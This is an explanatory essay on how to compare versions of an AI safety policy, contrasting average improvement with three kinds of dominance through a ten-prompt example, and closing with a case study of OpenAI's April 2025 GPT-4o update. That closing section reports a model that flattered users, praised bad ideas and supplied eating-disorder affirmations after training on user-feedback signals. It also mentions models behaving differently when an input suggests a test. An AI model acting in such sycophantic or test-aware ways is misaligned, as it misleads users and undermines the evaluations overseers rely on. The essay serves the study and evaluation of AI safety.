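# Per-case dominance and aggregate improvement in comparing versions of an AI safety policy

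## What is compared, and four meanings of "better"

Before an AI developer replaces a system, it normally tests the new version against the old one. The safety tests measure how often each version explains how to build a weapon, helps with a fraud, gives medical advice that could hurt someone or, when it works on a user's computer, deletes files it should have left alone. If the results look good, the developer announces that the new version is safer. "Safer" can mean at least four things, and an update can be safer in one sense but not in another. The new version may do less harm on average. It may score at least as well as the old one on each of several measures. It may cause harm above any given level of severity no more often than the old one, whatever level is chosen. Or it may do at least as well on every test input.

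### Safety policies and their replacement

This use of the word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* defines a policy as a mapping from states to the probabilities of selecting each possible action. For a chatbot, the state is the conversation so far and the action is the reply. A safety policy is everything that determines how a system responds to a request: the trained model, the instructions the developer puts before each conversation, and the filters that block some requests and replies. It is not a written company policy. Changing any of these parts produces a new safety policy, even if the product keeps its name.

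Such changes are frequent. Google released four models in its fast, cheap Gemini Flash line within 106 days, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) for May 28 announce an update to GPT-5.5 Instant and the retirement of two older models. Six weeks later, OpenAI began rolling out GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT. The May update mostly changed style, making replies easier to read and less often too long. It was still a new safety policy, because the model that writes those replies also produces the refusals.

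Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, observe that developers judge each release almost entirely by its average accuracy. A new version with a higher average can still fail on inputs that the old version handled correctly.

### What goes into a comparison

The tester runs both versions on the same set of cases. A case is one test input, such as a prompt, a whole conversation, or a task for an agent (a system that acts through tools like a web browser). A grader, which may be a person, a program or another language model with a written scoring guide, gives each response a harm score, where higher is worse. Many tests record only pass or fail, which is a harm score of 0 or 1.

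Each case also has a weight, because some requests are far more common in real use than others. A tester who doesn't choose weights is giving every case the same weight. The tester uses the weighted scores to compute one or more metrics, such as the failure rate on prompts about self-harm. Testers often include a metric for needless refusals alongside the harm metrics, since a system that refused everything would otherwise look perfect. The version now in use, called the deployed version, is the baseline, and the proposed replacement is the candidate.

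Small differences in procedure can spoil a comparison between versions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as a guide mainly to capability tests, but its advice also applies to safety policies. The scoring criteria and graders should be the same for every version. Testers should check an automatic grader against human judgements on a sample of responses, and should record whether the safeguards were on or off. The safeguard setting matters here because, with the filters off, the tester is comparing two models rather than two safety policies.

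### Harm on one case is an average

A language model may reply differently to the same prompt because it normally draws each piece of text at random from a list of likely continuations. Testers can set the randomness (the "temperature") to zero, but according to the Network's guide, some variation remains, for instance from how a provider batches requests.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) splits the observed score on question i into s(i) = x(i) + ε(i), where x(i) is the expected score and ε(i) is random noise that averages zero. The harm of a version on case i, written h(i), is the x(i) part, which is the average harm score over all the replies the version might give. A version is worse on a case if its h(i) is higher, so one bad reply does not establish that it is worse.

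The distinction matters a lot when failures are rare. Suppose that on each of 1,000 cases the old version gives a harmful reply 2% of the time and the new version 1% of the time, and a tester runs each version once per case. On about ten cases, by chance, the old version's reply will be harmless and the new version's harmful, although the new version is safer on all 1,000. More runs per case reduce the problem, but telling 2% from 1% on a single case takes over a thousand replies from each version.

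An average over many cases hides this structure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes two sets of questions, one about small tables of data and one about logical fallacies. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on each. Compared with the fallacy questions, the models' results on the table questions were more consistent across repeated attempts at the same question but varied more between questions. The same 83% can therefore come from reliable success on most questions and reliable failure on a few, or from a moderate risk of error on every question, and the difference matters to someone who wants to know which users a system will fail.

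### The four criteria

The cases are numbered from 1 to n. Case i has weight w(i), and the weights add up to 1. On case i, the deployed version has expected harm h_old(i) and the candidate has expected harm h_new(i).

**Mean improvement** holds when the candidate's weighted average harm is lower. A large gain on one case can offset a loss on another, and the harm scale determines how large the gain must be. If a mild failure scores 1, a severe one scores 10, and all cases have equal weight, eleven fewer mild failures outweigh one more severe failure.

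**Pareto dominance** holds when the candidate is no worse on any metric and better on at least one. M_k denotes metric k, signed so that lower is better. A gain on one metric cannot offset a loss on another, but gains and losses can still offset each other within a metric, since each metric is usually an average itself. What Pareto dominance requires therefore depends heavily on the choice of metrics. It is equivalent to an improvement in one number if there is a single metric, and to per-case dominance if there is one metric per case.

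**First-order stochastic dominance** compares whole distributions of harm. Let S(t) be the weighted share of responses whose harm score is above a severity threshold t. The candidate dominates if its S(t) is no larger than the other version's at every threshold and smaller at one or more. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) uses this form for losses. Investment texts usually reverse the inequality, because there more is better. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, apply the idea to the harm costs of a language model, arguing that an average can miss rare catastrophic replies. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) cites work from 2018 onwards that used stochastic dominance to choose between models, and prefers a second-order variant for risk-averse choosers.

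**Per-case dominance** holds when the candidate's expected harm is no higher on any case and lower on at least one. Sutton and Barto's chapter ranks policies similarly, but by reward instead of harm. One policy is at least as good as another if its expected return is at least as high in every state. The finite problems in that chapter always have a policy that is at least as good as every other in every state. Such a policy can choose its action in each state separately. A language model has much less freedom because the same trained parameters produce all its replies, so fixing one reply can disrupt another.

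| Criterion | The candidate is better when | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean improvement | Σ w(i)·h_new(i) < Σ w(i)·h_old(i) | One average for each version |
| Pareto dominance | M_k(new) ≤ M_k(old) for every metric k, with < for at least one | One figure per metric for each version |
| First-order stochastic dominance | S_new(t) ≤ S_old(t) for every threshold t, with < for some t | The distribution of harm scores for each version |
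| Per-case dominance | h_new(i) ≤ h_old(i) for every case i, with < for at least one | Results for both versions, matched case by case |

Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, separates the last two with an example. One ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing on tails, and the other pays $2 on tails and nothing on heads. The second ticket is not better in every state, because it pays less on heads. It still stochastically dominates the first, because both tickets have an even chance of paying at least $1 and only the second can pay $2. The dispute over regressions (cases, categories or metrics on which the candidate is worse) is similar, with two groups of users in place of the two sides of the coin. Tarsney argues that a payoff is worth the same on heads as on tails, because its value should already include everything that matters about it. A tester can likewise argue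 that equal harm scores are equally bad whichever group they fall on. The reply is that the users who lose are different people from those who gain, some of them relied on the old behaviour, and few harm scores account for this.

Both relations can also be read as protection against a poor choice by the tester. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) restates Hadar and Russell's 1969 theorem that one distribution first-order dominates another exactly when its average utility is at least as high under every non-decreasing utility function. For harm, this means that a stochastically dominant candidate's average is no worse than the old version's on any severity scale, so long as worse responses never get lower scores. Per-case dominance gives the same assurance about how cases are weighted. If no case got worse, the average cannot get worse under any choice of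 weights, but if even one case did, the average will get worse when nearly all the weight is on that case.

Per-case dominance in expected harm guarantees stochastic dominance only under further conditions, such as pass/fail scoring or responses that never vary. Suppose the deployed version always scores 5 for harm on some case, while the candidate scores 0 nine times in ten and 10 the tenth time. The candidate lowers expected harm from 5 to 1, but raises the chance of a response worse than 5 from zero to 10%.

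When scores are pass/fail and each version gives a single answer per case, a failure of per-case dominance is called a negative flip, which is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. The rate of negative flips is defined in two ways. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides the number of flips by the total number of cases, while Sheng and Lu divide it by the number that the old version got right. If the old version passes 800 of 1,000 cases and the new one fails 40 of those 800, the rate is 4% by the older definition and 5% by the newer.

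Who can check a claim depends on the data it requires. Anyone with two published averages can check a claim about the mean. Category scores allow a Pareto comparison across categories. A tester who collects live conversations from each version separately gets two distributions but no matched cases, so they can test only for stochastic dominance, and only if the two groups of users asked for similar things. Checking per-case dominance requires the logs, which the Network's guide tells evaluators to keep because summary statistics are not enough on their own.

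Matched results are useful even for comparing means. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends comparing models on the same questions and analysing the results in pairs. The variance of the difference between scores A and B is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B), and the covariance term usually reduces the variance because a question that is hard for one version tends to be hard for the other.

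### From the test set to all inputs

Everything so far concerns the cases in the test. NIST separates accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy across the broader universe of similar questions, and notes that two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second. If the test cases are drawn at random, the tester can use ordinary statistics to estimate an average over the broader universe, with an error bar.

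Per-case dominance does not extend in this way. A tester could draw 1,000 cases at random from real use, measure each perfectly, and find no regression even if 0.3% of real inputs were regressions. A sample of that size would miss all of them about one time in twenty. For a system with a million requests a day, 0.3% is 3,000 requests. A bigger sample lowers the regression rate that could go undetected, but not to zero. Stochastic dominance has a similar weakness for the most severe outcomes, since a finite sample may contain none of them. Safety cases are also seldom drawn at random, because people write many of them to provoke failures. The Network's guide adds that models may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test.

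Showing dominance over all possible inputs requires an argument about how the system works, and sometimes there is one. For example, if the candidate is the deployed version plus a filter that can only replace a reply with a refusal, it is no worse on any input, provided that a refusal is never more harmful than the reply it replaced. That condition may well be false when the user is in a medical emergency.

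### Versions that a criterion leaves unranked

Comparing means always ranks two versions or shows a tie, but the three dominance criteria give only partial rankings. If the candidate is better on one metric, threshold or case and worse on another, neither version dominates and the two are unranked, which does not mean they are equally good.

Dominance can fail to rank two options even when the choice seems easy. Tarsney compares saving 1,000 lives with probability 0.5 against saving 10 lives with probability 0.51. Almost everyone would choose the first, but neither option stochastically dominates, because the second is slightly more likely to save at least ten. Tarsney goes on to argue that enough uncertainty about everything else at stake would settle many such comparisons. A developer who insists on dominance and otherwise keeps the deployed version will sometimes reject a candidate that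 would have prevented a great deal of harm because of one trivial regression. Per-case dominance also gets harder to achieve as the test becomes more thorough, since every added case is another chance to fail. The mean can rank versions that dominance can't, because it trades harms against each other at whatever rates the weights and the scale imply. The Network's guide suggests averages for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk assessment, which seems right but incomplete, because it leaves the developer to decide what to do when the two disagree.

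### Better than the deployed version, or safe enough

All four criteria are relative to the deployed version. Suppose the deployed version helps with 40% of the fraud requests in a test, and the candidate helps with three quarters of those same requests and no others. The candidate dominates case by case, but it still helps with 30% of the fraud requests. If instead the deployed version fails 0.1% of the time and the candidate fails 0.2%, the candidate is a regression, but its failure rate may be well within any limit the developer would have set.

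Training methods also differ in whether they use an absolute or a relative standard. Chittepu and colleagues describe Safe RLHF, which tunes a model on human judgements while holding its average harm cost at or below a fixed limit. Their own method compares the model's costs with those of a reference model. To make the experiment fair, they set the fixed limit at −10, which amounted to a ten-point improvement on the reference model's average cost of about 0. An absolute limit can replace a relative one in this way only if the tester knows how harmful the baseline is, and only until the baseline changes.

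The baseline changes with every release. On a fixed set of cases, each of the four relations is transitive, so a series of true improvements never ends with a version worse than the first. Many developers would want to allow some tolerance for noise, but the comparison is then no longer transitive. If each release may add half a percentage point of failures, ten releases can add five points without any of them failing its test. Relative criteria are also inadequate for new abilities. If the deployed version was too weak to carry out a dangerous task, its measured harm on that task is zero, and a stronger candidate can at best equal it. Deciding whether the candidate's harm there is acceptable requires an absolute limit.

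## Ten test prompts on which the four definitions disagree

The four definitions disagree on this invented test of ten prompts. Prompts A to E are ordinary questions. A, for example, asks for the right dose of a cold medicine. Prompts F to J ask for something harmful, and J asks for help stalking a former partner. Harm scores run from 0 to 10, and all ten prompts have the same weight. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that a version's reply to a given prompt never changes.

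| Version | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 2.8 |
| Candidate 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 2.5 |
| Candidate 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Candidate 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1.0 |

All three candidates lower the mean, and candidate 3 lowers it by far the most. Candidate 1 lowers the scores on E, H and J by one point each and leaves the rest unchanged, so it dominates the deployed version case by case. Candidate 2 lowers the score on the stalking request from 9 to 0 and the scores on four other prompts by one point each, but its answer about cold medicine goes from harmless to a score of 8. Candidate 3's answers are harmless on nine prompts and slightly worse than the deployed version's on the tenth.

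To check for stochastic dominance, a tester counts the replies that score above each threshold.

| Replies scoring above | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed | 8 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Candidate 1 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Candidate 2 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Candidate 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

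Candidates 1 and 2 never have a larger count than the deployed version, and each has a smaller count at one or more thresholds, so both stochastically dominate it. Candidate 3 has much smaller counts at thresholds up to 5, but it gives one reply that scores above 9 and the deployed version gives none, so neither stochastically dominates the other.

Candidate 2 also stochastically dominates candidate 1. A developer who looks only at the distribution of harm should therefore prefer candidate 2, which recommends a dangerous dose, over candidate 1, which made nothing worse.

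### From single cases to the distribution, and on to the mean

With fixed replies, per-case dominance implies stochastic dominance. If no prompt got worse, every prompt on which the candidate scores above a given threshold t also scored above t under the deployed version, so the candidate's count above t cannot be larger. At least one prompt also improved. If its score fell from 5 to 3, for example, it left the count above 3 and no other prompt entered, so that count is smaller.

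Stochastic dominance in turn implies a lower mean. A reply with a score of 4 is counted in four columns of the second table (above 0, above 1, above 2 and above 3), so each row adds up to the version's total harm. For the deployed version, the total is 8 + 6 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 28, and the mean over the ten prompts is 2.8. If no entry in the candidate's row is larger and at least one is smaller, the candidate's total is smaller, and so is its mean. For scores that are not whole numbers, the mean is the integral ∫S(t)dt over the range of the scale.

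Neither implication holds in reverse. Candidate 2 dominates stochastically but not case by case, and candidate 3 has a lower mean but does not dominate stochastically.

The first of the two proofs depends on the replies being fixed, as the example with the score of 5 in the previous section showed. If replies vary, per-case dominance in expected harm still implies a lower mean, because smaller numbers have a smaller average.

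On a pass/fail test, where each reply scores 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure, the mean score is the failure rate, and it determines the whole distribution. Claiming that the whole distribution of harm improved therefore means only that the failure rate fell. Per-case dominance is still a stronger condition.

### Every severity scale at once

Scoring the stalking reply 9 rather than 90 was a judgment call. Such choices affect the mean but not stochastic dominance, as long as the order of severity stays the same. Statisticians were already comparing ways to order distributions by 1955, when Lehmann set out several definitions in *Ordered Families of Distributions*. The theorem mentioned in the previous section, from Hadar and Russell's *Rules for ordering uncertain prospects* (1969), links stochastic dominance to averages under every scale. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Stochastic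 Dominance* prove it in both directions, and the proof carries over easily to harm scores.

If the candidate stochastically dominates the deployed version and both lists of scores are sorted from lowest to highest, the candidate's score is no higher at any rank. A new scale that keeps the order of severity cannot reverse any of these comparisons, so the candidate's average on that scale is no higher either. It is strictly lower if the scale gives each higher level of severity a higher number. If the candidate does not dominate because it exceeds some threshold more often, its average is worse on the scale that counts every score above that threshold as 1 and every other score as 0.

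Whether candidate 3 has the better average depends on the scale. On the original scores, its average is much lower, 1.0 against 2.8. If the tester squares every score, so that severe harms count for more, the averages are 10.0 and 15.2. With cubes, they are 100.0 and 105.4. With fourth powers, candidate 3 is worse, at 1,000 against about 823. The tester could also change only the value of a 10. If a 10 means that somebody dies, and the tester thinks a death should count for more than 28 points, candidate 3 has the higher average.

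No such change of scale can count against candidate 2, and neither can risk measures that give extra weight to the worst replies. But the theorem covers only scales that treat a given score the same way on every prompt. Some people would say that an 8 on a question about a cold remedy is worse than a 9 on a request that the deployed version already handled badly. That view may be reasonable, but it depends on more than the score, so such a scale cannot express it.

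The theorem also takes the weights as given. If questions like A make up more than about 15% of real use and the other nine prompts share the rest equally, Candidate 2 has a higher average than the deployed version, even on the original scale. Candidate 1 is at least as good as the deployed version under any weights.

Since stochastic dominance leaves many pairs unranked, Chittepu and colleagues also measure how far one distribution falls short of dominating another. Their measure compares the two sorted lists and averages the gaps in one direction only. Candidate 3 is worse than the deployed version only at the top rank, 10 against 9, an average of 0.1 points per prompt, while the gaps in its favour average 1.9. The violation therefore looks small, but its size depends on the severity scale, a dependence that stochastic dominance avoids.

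### A pairing with no losers

By Strassen's theorem, the new scores stochastically dominate the old ones exactly when the two sets can be paired so that no new score is worse than the old score it is paired with. For scores on a single scale, sorting both lists and matching them by rank gives such a pairing whenever one exists. *A monotone isomorphism theorem* (2015) calls this pairing the quantile coupling.

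For candidate 2, an even simpler pairing matches every prompt with itself, except A and J, which trade places. The old score on A (0) goes with the new score on J (0), and the old score on J (9) goes with the new score on A (8). No pair gets worse, but the last one compares the old version's answer to a stalker's request with the new version's answer to a question about cold medicine. The person with the cold used to get a harmless answer and now gets a dangerous one. The pairing that the theorem guarantees need not be the actual one, in which each prompt goes with itself, and a tester who has sorted the scores can no longer tell whether it is.

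The theorem takes its name from Strassen's *The Existence of Probability Measures with Given Marginals* (1965), which examines when a joint distribution with two given marginals exists. In *On Strassen's Theorem on Stochastic Domination* (1999), Lindvall calls the usual attribution "formally misleading" because Strassen mentions the result only briefly, as an application of a more general theorem. Lindvall suspected that few people had read the original, and confirmed this by asking some colleagues.

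Lindvall also shows that among the pairings with no losers, there is always one with as many exact ties as any pairing could have. The deployed version and candidate 2 have six scores in common (two 0s, two 1s, a 2 and a 3). Someone who saw only the two distributions could therefore conclude that six prompts might have stayed the same, four improved and none got worse. In fact, four stay the same, five improve and one gets much worse.

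Strassen's theorem is more useful when harm has several dimensions, because outcomes can't then be paired by sorting them. Suppose each reply has one score for physical danger and another for loss of privacy, and one reply counts as at least as bad as another only if it is at least as bad on both. A set of outcomes is "increasing" if, whenever it contains an outcome, it also contains everything worse. The candidate dominates if its replies fall in each increasing set no more often than the deployed version's do. The theorem then still guarantees a pairing in which the candidate's reply is never worse on either score, but the proof is harder, and Lindvall knew of an easy one only for finite sets and for scores on a line.

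*Strassens theorem* (Jukna and Sergeev, 2025) proves the finite case by taking the largest partial pairing that has no losers and showing that it leaves no outcomes unpaired. Suppose some were left over. If a chain of exchanges could make room for more, the pairing would not be the largest. If there were no such chain, the leftover outcomes would lead to an increasing set on which dominance fails, contradicting the assumption that dominance holds.

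Checking each dimension separately is not enough to compare two versions. Suppose the old version gives two replies, one harmless and one that is both dangerous and a breach of privacy. The new version also gives two, one that is only dangerous and one that only breaches privacy. Separate metrics for danger and privacy show a tie, because half of each version's replies are dangerous and half breach privacy. But the two versions are unranked, because no pairing of their replies makes one version at least as good as the other in every pair. Both new replies are worse than the old harmless one, and the old reply with both faults is worse than either new one.

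### Category averages

The place of Pareto dominance in the chain from per-case dominance to the mean depends on the metrics. Developers often report one average per category, and there are at least two sensible ways to sort the ten prompts into categories. Suppose A, C, E, G and J are in English and the other five are in Spanish. The table gives the total harm in each category when the prompts are grouped by language and when they are grouped by kind of request.

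| Version | English (A, C, E, G, J) | Spanish (B, D, F, H, I) | Ordinary questions (A to E) | Harmful requests (F to J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed | 15 | 13 | 4 | 24 |
| Candidate 1 | 13 | 12 | 3 | 22 |
| Candidate 2 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 13 |
| Candidate 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Candidate 2 passes the Pareto test when its replies are sorted by language, because it improves in both categories. It fails when the same replies are sorted by kind of request, because harm on ordinary questions more than doubles. The English average doesn't show the regression on prompt A because it also includes prompt J, where harm fell by more than it rose on A.

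Whether candidate 2 passes depends on whether A and J are in the same category. If they are, the nine points saved on J outweigh the eight lost on A, and no other prompt got worse, so every category passes. If they are in different categories, A's category fails, because the savings on C, E, H and I total only four points. Candidate 2 passes with 56 of the 126 ways to split ten prompts into two groups of five, and fails with the other 70. A developer could get either result by choosing the categories after seeing the scores, so it should choose them beforehand.

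Candidate 3 passes under both groupings in the table, although it does not dominate stochastically. It would fail only if J were alone in its category or grouped only with A, B or both, on which the deployed version already scored 0. In any other grouping, it removes at least one point of harm from the other prompts in J's category, which offsets the one point it adds to J.

Candidate 3 passes the test for Pareto dominance on category averages but fails the one for stochastic dominance, and candidate 2 does the opposite when the tester groups prompts by kind of request, so neither kind of dominance implies the other. If the categories cover all the cases, Pareto dominance implies a lower overall mean, because that mean is a weighted average of the category means. Per-case dominance implies that no category average gets worse, however the tester draws the categories.

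Splitting categories makes the Pareto test stricter. A candidate that passes with ten narrow categories also passes after the tester merges some of them, but a candidate that passes with merged categories may fail once they are split. Two broad groupings that cut across each other, such as language and kind of request, can give different results. The tester can also use metrics other than category averages. If each metric is the share of replies above one threshold, which gives ten metrics in this example, Pareto dominance is the same as stochastic dominance.

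### New failures behind a lower failure rate

Suppose the developer had recorded only passes and failures, counting any score above 5 as a failure. The deployed version would fail on I and J, and Candidate 2 would fail only on A. Candidate 2 would halve the failure rate, from 20% to 10%, but would fail on a prompt that the deployed version passes.

To see how common this could be in general, let p be the old failure rate, q the new one, and x the share of cases that the old version passed and the new version fails. These three numbers determine the shares of cases that both versions pass, that both fail, and that only the new version passes.

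| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 1 − p − x | x | 1 − p |
| Old version fails | p − q + x | q − x | p |
| Total | 1 − q | q | 1 |

No share of cases can be negative. The four cells in the middle therefore require x ≤ 1 − p, x ≥ 0, x ≥ q − p and x ≤ q. Together,

max(0, q − p) ≤ x ≤ min(q, 1 − p).

Any value in this range is possible. The limits are called the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. In *Sensitivity analysis for the probability of benefit in randomized controlled trials*, Ciocănea-Teodorescu, Gabriel and Sjölander (2025) give the mirror-image bounds for the share of patients whom a treatment helps.

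Suppose the failure rate on a 1,000-case test falls from 10% to 5%, so that failures drop from 100 to 50. Anywhere from 0 to 50 of the remaining failures could be new. If none are new, the update fixed 50 old failures and broke nothing. If all 50 are new, it fixed all 100 old failures and broke 50 cases that used to work. An announcement that failures halved would be true in both cases. Whenever the old failure rate is below 50% and the new rate, q, is lower still, the upper limit on the rate of new failures is q, so the two rates alone can't rule out that every remaining failure is new.

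The upper extreme is unlikely in practice because the results of two versions are usually correlated, but the number of new failures can still be large. If failures under the two versions were independent, new failures would make up q(1 − p) of all cases, or 4.5% in this example. That is nine tenths of the remaining failures. Ciocănea-Teodorescu and colleagues consider independence almost always unrealistic for a patient's two possible outcomes, and it seems no more realistic here. If the odds of failure under the new version were instead about 12 times as high on cases that the old version failed as on cases that it passed, the correlation would be strong, but half of the remaining failures would still be new.

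Results by category can narrow the range. In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) applies the bounds within each group that the data can distinguish, averages them, and proves that no tighter bounds are possible without further assumptions. Suppose the test has two categories of equal size. The failure rate falls from 20% to 2% in one and rises from 0% to 8% in the other, so the overall rate falls from 10% to 5%. All the failures in the second category must be new, so new failures make up between 4% and 5% of all cases. Using only the overall rates, the range would be 0% to 5%.

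Results by category can also rule out new failures. Suppose the old version failed on every case in one category that makes up a tenth of the test, the new version fails on half of them, and neither fails anywhere else. The overall rates are again 10% and 5%, but this time there cannot be any new failures. Kallus shows that, in general, the data determine the exact number of new failures only if, in every group where the two versions differ, at least one of them always has the same outcome. Ordinary test categories will seldom meet this condition.

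Kallus also extends the bounds to scores with more than two values. Using these bounds and only the sorted scores of the deployed version and candidate 2, a tester can conclude only that between zero and seven of the ten prompts got worse. The limits for candidate 1 are the same. In fact, one prompt got worse under candidate 2 and none did under candidate 1. For candidate 3, the lower limit is one, because no prompt scores as high as 10 under the deployed version, so the prompt that scores 10 under candidate 3 must have got worse.

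### When a treatment helps on average and harms some people

Most of the literature on these bounds comes from medicine and social policy, where nobody can observe what would have happened to the same person under the other treatment. Kallus discusses the same problem for online products. If half of users click under the old design and half click under the new one, the change may have affected nobody, or it may have made every user who clicked stop and every user who didn't click start. Kallus argues that a change with no average effect "cannot in earnest be called" harmless. Unlike a doctor, an AI tester can run both versions on the same prompt, so only someone without the matched results needs the bounds.

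Counting the people who lose doesn't settle how much their losses should matter. In *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026) recount a much-debated example by Mueller and Pearl, in which a treatment cuts the death rate by 28 percentage points among both women and men. It saves 28% of women and harms none, but among men it saves 49% and kills 21% who would have lived without it. Anyone who had only the averages would treat the two groups alike. Mueller and Pearl could separate them because they also had data from outside the experiment, which is rare. Scauda and colleagues find it hard to say whether men should be refused the treatment, but they think women should clearly come first if there is not enough for everyone.

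They look for the change that raises the average outcome most while keeping harm within a set limit, assuming the worst case that the data allow. They do not require zero harm because they regard it as often unrealistic for a policy that covers a whole population. Under fairly general conditions, the solution is to switch groups over in order of their average gain divided by their worst-case harm.

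In one of their examples, switching treatment raises the success rate of one group from 15% to 65% and that of another from 55% to 95%. The first group gains 50 points and the second gains 40. But up to 15% of the first group could be people who would succeed under the old treatment and fail under the new one, compared with at most 5% of the second. Dividing each gain by that maximum gives scores of 3.3 and 8, so the second group should switch first. A developer could do something similar by sending some categories of request to the new version and keeping the old one for the rest.

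Avoiding harm to individuals sometimes lowers the average outcome only slightly. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) includes an example in which four patients each choose between surgery and medication at two points. Surgery at both points gives the best total outcome, 30, but in half of the cases the patient would have done better on medication. Using surgery only the first time lowers the total to 29 and the share of such cases to a quarter. Candidates 1 and 2 present a similar choice. Candidate 1 gives up two of a possible five points of total harm reduction, but nobody gets a worse answer than before.

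Sawant and Stensrud (2026), in *Counterfactual harm*, object to counting the people who end up worse off. They describe three options for tuberculosis patients: no treatment, strong antibiotics and weak antibiotics. Outcomes range from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects). They give only the distribution of outcomes under each option. Six patients with the following outcomes would match those distributions.

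| Option | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Patient 4 | Patient 5 | Patient 6 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.5 |

Four of the six patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and four do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet four do worse on weak antibiotics than on no treatment. A clinic that started with no treatment and switched whenever more patients gained than lost would move to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, leaving most of its patients worse off than at the start. Sawant and Stensrud conclude that decisions should rest on average utility, which can't produce such a cycle and which accounts for how much each patient gains or loses.

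The objection is sound against counting winners and losers, including in AI releases. A developer that replaced its system whenever a candidate improved more cases than it worsened could go through the same sequence, and would not notice if it compared each version only with the one before. The objection does not apply to per-case dominance, because dominance is transitive.

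## The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which passed its average tests and was withdrawn

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version did well in OpenAI's tests on fixed prompts and in a trial on real users, but it was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. OpenAI had no score for sycophancy, the harm that mattered most here, whereas every reply in the ten-prompt example had a harm score. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release.

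OpenAI published two accounts. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* appeared within days and attributed the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback from users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, is longer and explains how the company trained the update and decided to release it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes events from inside the company, based on The New York Times's interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

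### What changed

To make an update, OpenAI first trains the model on examples of ideal replies and then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to prompts, the replies are scored using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply, and their weights shape how the finished model behaves. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included newer data and changes to how the model used its memory of a user.

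In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Under any of the four definitions, three changes can each improve on the deployed version, even case by case, and still make it worse in combination. OpenAI tested the combination, but not for sycophancy.

Some of the results were merely silly. When a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Other results were more serious. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a Bloomberg test in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and quotes the aphorisms that ChatGPT supplied. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

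OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt (the instructions that precede each conversation) to reduce the model's flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it was one of the "sycophant-y" versions that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained about. Staff called it GG and the withdrawn version HH. GG dated from late March, and OpenAI didn't go back further because that would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback undid the regression from GG to HH but didn't fix any problems GG already had.

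### How OpenAI decided to release it

The engineers made many candidates and kept the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety. The offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI later said that these results "generally looked good".

The safety evaluations could block a launch. Most dealt with users who wanted help doing harm, although OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. OpenAI had some tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release. A model that tells an ordinary user that a bad idea is brilliant could pass all of these tests.

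OpenAI then ran small-scale A/B tests, giving a candidate to some users and not to others. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences between replies, and patterns of use. HH did best, and four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

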